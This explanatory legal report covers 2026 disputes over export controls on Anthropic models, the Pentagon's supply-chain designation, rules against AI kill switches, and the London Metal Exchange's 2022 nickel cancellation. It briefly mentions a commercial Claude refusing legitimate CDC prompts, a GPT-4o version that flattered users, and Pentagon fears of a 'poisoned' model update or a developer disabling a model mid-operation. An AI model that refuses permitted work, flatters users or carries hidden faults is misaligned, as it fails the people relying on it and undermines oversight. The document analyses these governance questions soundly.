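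The decision was rational on the first evening. The order was already in force, each foreign user might count as a violation, and any check Anthropic improvised that night would have let some through. Anthropic was not careless to lack a system for sorting users by nationality, because Commerce had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model and the company had no reason of its own to build one. Developers will find it harder to use that excuse in future. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of users.

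Proportionality is a more demanding test, and Anthropic's case under it is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Fable 5 had a very large number of users, most of them anonymous, so no narrower measure would have ensured compliance as reliably that night. Mythos 5 had a small number of partners whom Anthropic had chosen. The company could have telephoned them and asked each to confirm in writing that only citizens and permanent residents would use the model. Some might have refused or lacked the records to answer, but Anthropic has not explained publicly why it could not try. The difficulty of checking nationality in real time was therefore a much weaker reason for halting Mythos 5 than Fable 5.

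The case for the shutdown also weakened with time, because a reason to shut down for one night doesn't justify staying down for 18 days. PixelMind AI (2026), a little-known website, reported a revised Anthropic privacy policy that would have let the company check identity documents from July 8. If the report is accurate, Anthropic may have been preparing to let verified Americans back in, and the government settled before it did. The company could also argue that, because talks went on daily and both sides wanted a quick end, a new identity system might have been useless by the time it was ready. That is a fair argument for the first week, but by the third a reviewer would want to see records showing that someone had weighed it.

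According to Reddie (2026), the partial release of June 26 let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again together with their foreign employees, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The release supports the case for a narrower halt less than it first seems to. Access by organization was workable partly because Commerce had stopped asking the organizations to sort people by nationality, and Anthropic could not have granted itself that exception on June 12. The release is better evidence against the government, which could have written the exception into its first letter.

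Each of the two decisions might also cause part of a customer's loss. Legion's developers in Canada would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had complied as narrowly as possible. Any American colleagues lost it only because Anthropic cut off everyone.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Congress gave the department its general power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letters let it act without first publishing a rule and inviting comment, and it has often used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

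Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits well. The first, section 744.22 of the export rules, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lutnick applied it to nearly all non-Americans and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That is closer to the government's concern, but the same section sets out a process of consultation between agencies and public notice. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether he had followed that process and, if not,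 what allowed him to bypass it.

A more basic doubt is whether anything left the country. The export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, as when an engineer shows secret designs to a visiting colleague. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

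The Harvard essay gives three reasons for thinking that this isn't a release. First, Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because access alone reveals nothing. Second, the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Third, the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code. The third reason answers the government's most likely argument, that a foreign company could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has warned about this practice, known as distillation. But if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model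 one.

The government could also argue that answers that help someone build a cyberweapon are themselves controlled, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised this possibility and called the legal framework "facially plausible". However, he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the published text imposes the license requirement on the models without mentioning particular answers. An order limited to dangerous answers would also be much narrower than a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein noted another problem for the government. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and the members who voted for it presumably thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

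After the text was released, *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) concluded that there was no export to restrict. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), a partner in an export law practice, found the government's case persuasive. She argued that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible transfer first and settle the technical merits later. That is a sensible way to handle an emergency, but it assumes that a transfer was taking place and that somebody would settle the merits afterward.

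### What a court could still review

Anyone who sues the federal government over an order usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down agency action that is arbitrary or ignores important evidence. But the U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions carried out under this part of the export statute from the Act's sections on public rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review, including the test for arbitrary action. The National Academies noted the same exemption in the export statute of 1979.

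The customers who lost Fable 5 therefore can't ask a court to apply the ordinary American version of the rationality test to Lutnick's order, so they can't win by showing that he gave no reasons or that weaker models could do the same thing. The statute makes two exceptions, both concerning civil penalties. Anthropic might have obtained a formal hearing by defying the order and waiting for Commerce to seek a fine, but few companies would take that risk to argue about a jailbreak.

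Two kinds of claim survive. One is that officials went beyond the powers that Congress gave them. In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington considered such a claim under the export statute and rejected it. These claims are hard to win because the challenger must show that the agency disregarded a clear limit, and a debatable reading of an unclear word isn't enough. The argument about "release" is a good one, but it may fail because the law is unclear about how the word applies to a hosted model. The mismatch with section 744.22 looks more promising because that section is clearly limited to military intelligence in certain countries, and a ban that covers a tourist from Portugal goes beyond that limit.

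The exemption also doesn't mention constitutional claims, and American courts are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred such claims without saying so. A customer could argue that the government took away a contractual right without notice or a fair hearing, or that it restricted access to information in breach of the First Amendment. Anthropic could have argued that officials were punishing it for its earlier disputes with the administration, which had already led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Such a claim would at least let a court look for pretext. Rozenshtein records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. That would help Anthropic's case but wouldn't prove what motivated Lutnick, an official in a different department.

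The two decisions therefore face very uneven scrutiny. Officials who ordered the ban without stating reasons are exempt from the ordinary test, but Anthropic, which acted under threat of prosecution, has no comparable exemption if a customer sues over its contract.

### A settlement without a standard

Anthropic had good reason to negotiate, since even a strong lawsuit could have left its best models off the market for months. Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the export statute and the law on economic emergency powers. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which left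 little for a judge to vacate. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government seems likely to repeat its action, but a customer has less reason to pay for a lawsuit once its service is restored.

The terms of the settlement are known only in outline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 26 that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the conditions for lifting the controls included Anthropic proactively detecting and addressing security risks and cooperating with the government. Anthropic was more specific. It promised early access for government testers to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks,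 staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. The company said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals, so an outsider can't tell which of them the government extracted and which Anthropic would have offered anyway.

Neither side established who had been right about the danger. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the order is hard to justify. But that account comes from Anthropic, and the government has an equally convenient interpretation, that the order worked by getting the company to patch the flaw and promise to cooperate.

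The House members had asked Lutnick for information that a court would probably have wanted too, including the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, the name of the official who could restore access, and whether other developers had received similar letters. Hoefer argues that the government can already test models and lacks only a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Neither of the letters that ended the dispute is known to contain such a standard.

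Anthropic has begun drafting its own standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They propose to score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two because weaker models could do the same work and the work was narrow. It might score high on the last because asking a model to fix flawed code takes no special knowledge. The overall result would depend on how the companies weight the four scores. The companies put the comparison with existing tools first, and so adopt the approach to risk that favored Anthropic in June.

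The government has continued to decide who may use new models. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

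## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer's fear of being switched off

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. The Pentagon had said it feared that Anthropic might one day choose to cut off the military. Most customers who lose an AI system lose money or time, but if a military unit relies on one to read intelligence during an operation, people may die. A judge who later finds that the developer acted in bad faith can't undo that harm.

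### From contract dispute to security risk

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance with those limits in place.

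In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

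On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might tamper with its systems.

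### Could Anthropic interfere?

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He later described two episodes behind this fear. In the first, by his account, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a red line. In the other, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop it.

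The more serious complaint is about the real-time call. If nobody at Anthropic answers, a commander has to wait or break the contract, even though the software still works. But the Pentagon could reject such a term in negotiations, and the term gave Anthropic no technical means of stopping anything.

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work described those technical means in sworn declarations. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot access, alter or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring cannot block anything.

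The ordinary commercial version of Claude is different because its safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found while using this version that it refused some legitimate prompts, a problem that Anthropic and its partners later fixed. A hospital using the commercial service is therefore more exposed to interference by the developer than the Pentagon is.

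The government never rebutted Anthropic's account, and it changed its own position. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version. This fear is harder to dismiss, since tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to every supplier of large AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than anyone else's.

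### Two statutes and two results

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She held that the first statute, section 3252 of the military code, concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier's open insistence on contract terms doesn't qualify. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage military software. The court therefore found that the customer, the Pentagon, had acted on a pretext. Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published in October, described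 a permanent injunction and no further action in the California case.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into a running system, and that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

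ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Good faith is therefore no defense. If a developer found a dangerous fault and trained its next model to refuse the affected task, that change could also count as manipulation, although the Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security.

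Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20 the court had not decided whether to grant it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the rest of the government can use it.

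### How much the claim of urgency counted

Lin gave the government's claim of urgency almost no weight. She accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hear objections later, as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government freezes it. But they need a specific reason for haste, and the Pentagon had given none. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so even if it feared poisoned updates, it had time to hear from Anthropic first. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access.

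Lin also pointed out that the government had shown no harm from the five months in which her preliminary injunction blocked the designation. But the designation under the other statute remained in force throughout, which weakens this argument.

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the government. On April 8 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) denied Anthropic's request for a stay. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the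 government's lost trust in its supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

Whether urgency decided the final ruling is less clear. Hegseth had declared an "urgent national security interest", but the Pentagon then allowed 180 days to remove Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said in its rehearing petition that the majority excused the missing notice because hearing from the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that is accurate, the majority relied on the futility of a hearing much more than on a lack of time. The same reasoning would excuse an official who skipped a hearing because he had already made up his mind.

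The long removal period makes sense if the Pentagon mainly feared losing Claude suddenly, because it needed time to find a replacement. It makes much less sense if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because the suspect software kept running for months.

### The rule against switches

President Trump addressed the fear of a sudden cut-off more broadly in a directive dated June 5, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a week before the export-control order against Fable 5. The directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system their people rely on.

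The sentence doesn't make clear whether its words about approval apply only to modification. If they do, the rule bars a supplier from having an off switch at all, even one it would use only with permission. White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, applies the approval requirement to disabling and degrading too, and says approval must come first. On either reading, the rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use the switch might not satisfy it. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up the demand as "no 'kill switches'". Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

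Claude Gov, as Anthropic described it in court, already comes close to meeting this rule. The rule would require bigger changes to models that run on a supplier's own servers.

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a pretext in time. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it thought Claude unreliable and partly on principle. If Anthropic could switch Claude off and did so as an operation began, no commander could tell whether the reason was technical or moral, and the engineers might honestly hold both views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This applies to honest suppliers too, because a shutdown over a false alarm raised in good faith can lead to as many deaths as one made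 on a pretext.

But the rule could also delay a halt that everyone would want. Suppose that Anthropic's researchers, testing their own copy of a model, find that it sometimes confuses friendly and enemy positions when it summarizes long reports. Anthropic could withdraw a commercial service at once, but it could only warn the Pentagon, and analysts might keep acting on bad summaries while officials decided whether to believe the warning. Officials who have spent months calling a supplier hostile might well see its warning as another attempt at a veto. The people at risk would include allied soldiers and civilians who had no say in the arrangement.

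The memorandum states no exception for malfunctions. It doesn't name an official to receive a warning or set a deadline for a reply. It defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with technical malfunctions, but the published text never uses the term again. Agencies could cover malfunctions in their contracts, and a planned classified annex might also cover them.

### Who should be able to stop a military system

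The mildest compromise is to require the supplier to give notice before it halts a system. Anthropic offered a generous version of this when Amodei promised to help with a move to another supplier, which would suit a disagreement over policy. In an emergency, a few hours' notice might let a commander finish an operation or call it off. But the supplier could still halt the system over the customer's objection, which a unit under fire could not accept.

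A joint decision prevents this by giving each side a veto over a halt, so the system keeps running while they disagree. Government approval under the memorandum would work roughly this way. A joint decision also needs a default for when nobody answers, and the right default depends on what the system does. Stopping by default, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, would suit a system that picks targets, because a wrong answer may kill someone. For a system that translates distress calls, it would be safer to keep running with a warning on the screen.

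The dispute matters less if commanders have a working substitute, because they then lose less from a halt. Since installed Claude models don't change, the Pentagon could keep an earlier approved version ready. The memorandum also tells agencies to prepare to bring in models from several vendors. But an earlier version may share the fault that prompted the halt, and a rival's model will respond differently to the same instructions. Trade associations told the California court that their members would have to reengineer products to remove Claude. Staff would need to practice with the substitute before an emergency.

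Under the last arrangement, only the customer can halt the system, as the Pentagon already can with Claude Gov. Lin said in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin's injunction (2026) expressly left it free to do so. Customers can misuse this power too. After Trump's post in February, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and on March 2 the health department told employees to work out what depended on it. The government made all the abrupt cut-offs described in the California ruling.

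For most military systems, it still seems best to let only the customer halt the system, with a tested fallback in place. The supplier could not then use a halt as a pretext, and the customer could still act quickly if the contract named a duty officer who must answer the supplier's warnings in writing by a deadline. The Pentagon would also have to share some of what it sees, such as Claude Gov's risk scores, or the supplier may never notice the fault.

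A small hospital can't copy this arrangement because it lacks the servers to run its own model and the staff to test one. Its supplier will still be able to switch the model off, so the hospital has to rely on early notice and on a fallback that its staff know how to use.

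## The London Metal Exchange cancels a morning's nickel trades

None of the AI disputes so far has produced a ruling on whether a company acted lawfully when it stopped its own system in an emergency. Two English courts have ruled on that question for the London Metal Exchange (LME), a private company that runs the world's main market for industrial metals. On the morning of March 8, 2022, the LME suspended nickel trading and then cancelled about $12 billion of trades already agreed. Traders who lost their profits sued, and the LME won in both courts. A regulator later fined it for being badly prepared for such an emergency.

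### How a price rise could ruin the exchange's members

The trades were mostly contracts to deliver nickel in three months. A trader who has promised to sell nickel at a fixed price without owning any has a short position and loses money as the price rises. The exchange's sister company, LME Clear, acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, so it bears the loss if either side fails to pay. It protects itself by collecting collateral, or margin, from the exchange's members, the firms that may trade there directly. When prices move sharply, it makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral, sometimes due within an hour.

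A member that can't pay its margin calls may default, and LME Clear then takes over its positions. If those positions are short, LME Clear has to buy nickel contracts to close them, which pushes the price up and leads to further margin calls. *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024), the Court of Appeal's judgment on the cancellation, reports that Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, said the result could be described as a "death spiral".

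### Monday, March 7

The price of nickel had been rising since Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine in February. On Monday, March 7, it rose by about two-thirds, to $48,078 a tonne. That rise was nearly five times the next biggest one-day move in twenty years. LME Clear called for about $7 billion in margin that day. Three members paid late, and one was still in default at the end of the day.

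Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, thought the market was still orderly, because fear of sanctions on Russia could explain the price. Some members had asked for an automatic limit on price rises. A committee of specialists met at four o'clock and decided the idea needed more work.

Some of his colleagues were less sure of this explanation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British exchanges, later reviewed their emails. According to its *Final Notice* (2025), a board member asked that evening why aluminum had fallen 3 percent when Russia was a large producer of both metals. A manager replied that sanctions accounted for only the first 10 to 15 percent of the rise, and that the rest came from traders with short positions buying to limit their losses. The exchange told the FCA that it would review the situation between eight and nine the next morning, but trading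 reopened as usual at 1 a.m.

### Tuesday morning, hour by hour

A team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the market overnight and controlled the price bands, which automatically rejected orders too far from a reference price. As nickel climbed, the bands rejected more orders, and traders phoned and emailed to complain. At 04:49, with the price at about $60,000, the team switched the bands off. They emailed London but did not phone, and nobody there was reading email at that hour. The price reached $101,365 at 06:08.

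Chamberlain woke at about 05:30 and watched the price climb. He could find no economic or political event to explain it, and by about 05:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly. He guessed that the next margin calls would exceed $10 billion. From about 06:00, members rang and messaged him, worried about how they would pay. By 06:28 a board member had emailed the FCA to say that the exchange would need to suspend nickel trading that day.

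At 07:24 LME Clear's head of market risk circulated a calculation showing that, at a price of about $80,000, members would owe another $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. The executives expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four more were at risk. As far as he knew, the exchange had never in modern times had more than one member in default at once. After a 25-minute online meeting that began at 07:30, the LME suspended nickel trading at 08:15. It warned in its notice that it would also consider reversing or adjusting trades that members had already booked that day.

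Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met again at nine to decide what to do about those trades. He had the final say on the trades and Farnham had the final say on margin, but neither could sensibly decide alone. They discussed four options:

| Option | What the executives thought of it |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | Members would owe $19.75 billion, and several would probably default |
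| Keep the trades but base margin on Monday's closing price | LME Clear would guarantee trades at up to $100,000 a tonne with collateral based on about $48,000 |
| Keep the trades at adjusted prices | It would bind traders to prices they had never agreed |
| Cancel the trades | Sellers would lose their profits, but the exchange could avoid mass defaults |

The second option would have required only $570 million in extra margin, according to a spreadsheet that arrived about five minutes before the meeting ended. Farnham still thought some members might default, because they had paid so much the day before.

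The executives chose to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close, the last point at which he was confident the market had been sound. The LME announced at 12:05 that it was cancelling every nickel trade since midnight. OpenAI also went back to an earlier state when it replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one.

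Investigators later concluded that the cause was a short squeeze, in which traders who must buy at almost any price push the price up and increase their own losses. Tsingshan, a Chinese company that uses nickel, was one of several with large short positions. Much of this trading had taken place outside the exchange, where the LME couldn't see it. The market stayed closed until March 16, by which time Tsingshan had support from its banks. Nobody asked the courts to decide whether eight days was too long, so the case gives no guidance on how soon a company must restart.

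### Why a private company faced judicial review

Elliott, a pair of investment funds, said the cancellation had cost it $456 million in profit. Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at about $15 million. Both brought claims for judicial review, the procedure by which English courts check whether public bodies have acted lawfully.

The LME is a profit-making company in the Hong Kong stock exchange group, but everyone in the case agreed that it was open to judicial review because British law gives it regulatory duties. As a recognized exchange, it must keep its market orderly, and the law requires it to have the power to halt trading and, in exceptional cases, to cancel trades. Swift and Bright (2023) explained in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* that the exchange's rulebook isn't legislation and binds traders only because they agree to it by contract. The LME had therefore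 used a contractual power to carry out a public duty, and that duty made its decision open to review.

The same status protected the exchange from paying damages. Under section 291 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an exchange owes no damages for anything it does as a regulator unless it acts in bad faith or breaches the Human Rights Act. Neither claimant alleged bad faith. A trader suing an American futures exchange generally has to prove bad faith too. The claimants could ask for a declaration that the cancellation was unlawful, but to get money they had to show that it breached their human right to property.

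The LME therefore had immunity from most damages claims but still had to defend its reasoning in court. A legislature could treat AI developers the same way, sparing them ruinous claims over a halt while giving a hospital or a bank a way to find out whether the halt was lawful.

### Whether the exchange had the power, and used it fairly

Swift and Bright, sitting as the Divisional Court, dismissed both claims in November 2023. Elliott appealed, but Jane Street did not. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, although it rejected some of the Divisional Court's reasons that had favored the exchange. Lord Justice Males gave the judgment, and two other judges agreed.

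One of those reasons was consent. Swift and Bright had called it "highly significant" that experienced traders had agreed to rules that included a power to cancel trades. Males held that by accepting the rules Elliott had agreed only to lawful use of that power, so its consent couldn't justify a weaker standard of review. This matters to an AI developer that hopes a broad clause in its terms of service will persuade a reviewer to look less closely.

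Elliott first argued that the exchange had no power to cancel the trades. Elliott relied on technical standards that mention cancellation when an exchange's systems malfunction and that also require a published policy. Males replied that those standards cover automated trading, and Elliott had made its trades by a different route. The main legislation's only limit on the power is that the case must be exceptional. Males thought that trying to define such cases in advance might even be undesirable, and that the lack of a published policy would not have invalidated an otherwise lawful cancellation made to protect the market.

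Elliott also complained that the exchange had not asked for its views before wiping out its profits. Swift and Bright had given the exchange "a wide margin of discretion" over whom to consult. Males disagreed, holding that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair and must look very closely at any claim that there was no practical way to hear people first. After doing so, he accepted the exchange's claim. An online meeting open to every affected trader might have delayed the decision until the next day, and traders might not have wanted to reveal their positions to one another. During that delay, LME Clear might have had too little collateral, and members close to default could have gone on trading other metals.

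Males added that the 08:15 notice had given traders fair warning and nearly four hours to object. This is the least convincing part of his answer. Elliott learned of the notice within minutes, but it wasn't a member of the exchange, and the notice invited questions only from members. By then several members had told Chamberlain how much they feared the margin calls, and at least one had urged him to cancel. Nobody at the exchange sought out the sellers who would lose from a cancellation. The exchange was fortunate that, even by the time of the appeal, the only point Elliott could say it would have made was that the executives should choose the $570 million option, which they had already considered.

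### Whether Chamberlain knew enough

Elliott argued that, before cancelling the trades, Chamberlain should have found out why the price had risen, when the market had become disorderly and what his own staff had done to the price bands. Under English law, a court steps in only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought it had enough information. Males held that Chamberlain had enough, because he knew that the price rise was extreme and that no economic or political event explained it. "The market was in crisis and he needed to act," Males wrote. Learning about the short squeeze would only have confirmed that the market was disorderly.

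Elliott also relied on a document called the Kill Switch Procedure, which let the trading operations team halt the exchange's electronic platform. Elliott argued that only this team could declare the market disorderly. Males read the procedure as a way for junior staff to pass a concern upward, and found nothing in it that stopped the chief executive from deciding for himself. Someone challenging an AI developer's halt could make the same argument if the developer's emergency plan named one team as responsible for halts and an executive acted first. The plan should therefore say that others may act too.

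### Whether the cancellation was rational and proportionate

Swift and Bright gave the exchange's expertise considerable weight. In a passage Males quoted, they said review "must permit sensible latitude to decision-makers with specialist knowledge". They also thought it relevant that executives usually make such decisions urgently and "under conditions of great pressure". Males rejected the argument from consent but did not reject either of these reasons.

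Elliott's strongest argument on rationality was that $570 million was manageable, so the exchange could have kept the trades and collected margin at Monday's price. Males answered that margin has to cover what LME Clear would owe if members defaulted. With margin set at Monday's price, LME Clear would have guaranteed trades at up to $100,000 while holding too little collateral, in breach of its legal duties. Males called Farnham's view "entirely rational" and said he thought it was correct.

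That addition limits what the case shows about deference, because a court that agrees with a decision would uphold it under almost any standard of review. The judges did not have to decide whether they would uphold a cancellation they thought mistaken but defensible. That is when deference would matter most to a developer that halted a model over a false alarm.

Males also doubted one detail of the executives' reasoning. While nickel trading was suspended, LME Clear could not have bought contracts to close a defaulting member's position, so the death spiral could not have started until the market reopened. The executives don't seem to have considered this. The point made no difference to the result, because LME Clear would have lacked collateral in the meantime and would have faced the same danger on reopening.

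Elliott came closest to alleging a pretext when it said that the exchange had used its power to protect its members, or itself, at the expense of lawful sellers. The exchange did have an interest in the outcome, because LME Clear would have had to deal with the defaults and the members were its customers. Males found that the executives had plainly acted for the market as a whole, but the evidence for this came largely from the executives themselves. Swift and Bright noted that nobody had taken formal notes of the meetings, and that some passages in the witness statements read like later reconstructions of what the witness must have been thinking. They accepted the statements in general, partly because the claimants never applied to cross-examine the witnesses. A developer with equally poor records might do worse against an opponent who applied to cross-examine its witnesses.

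The property claim depended at first on how Elliott had traded. Jane Street had used the electronic platform, which completed its contracts quickly. Elliott had traded between offices, and the exchange had not finished processing its trades. Swift and Bright therefore held that Elliott had no property to lose. Males thought this distinction unrealistic, because only routine paperwork remained and nobody involved could have refused to complete it.

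Elliott still lost, because its right to the money had always depended on the exchange not lawfully cancelling the trades. Males added that any interference would have been proportionate. His test was whether a milder measure could have worked "without unacceptably compromising the objective". The only milder measure Elliott proposed was the $570 million option, which LME Clear could not legally take.

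### The fine for poor preparation

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 over the exchange's controls between January 3, 2018, and 08:15 on March 8, 2022, when trading stopped. The FCA made no finding against the suspension or the cancellation.

The FCA found that the exchange had not properly trained the trading operations staff who served as its first line of defense. They knew how to spot mistyped orders and faulty trading programs, but nobody had taught them that intentional trades could also make a market disorderly. Only senior managers could suspend the market, and all of them were off duty in Britain overnight. They were available by phone, but the guidance on when to call them was vague, and nobody had told the Hong Kong team that a committee had spent Monday afternoon discussing whether to limit the price. London staff instead mentioned in their handover email that they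 had switched off the price bands several times that day.

The exchange had earlier warnings about the bands. Staff had been switching them off in volatile markets for some years, because they thought their main task was to let genuine trades through. An internal report described the practice and some of its risks in October 2021. Earlier that year an outside reviewer had told the LME that it had no effective way to slow extreme price movements. The reviewer did not know about the wider of the two kinds of band, which the exchange had never announced and had barely mentioned in its own manuals. Managers replied that this band would slow such movements, but did not mention that staff sometimes turned it off.

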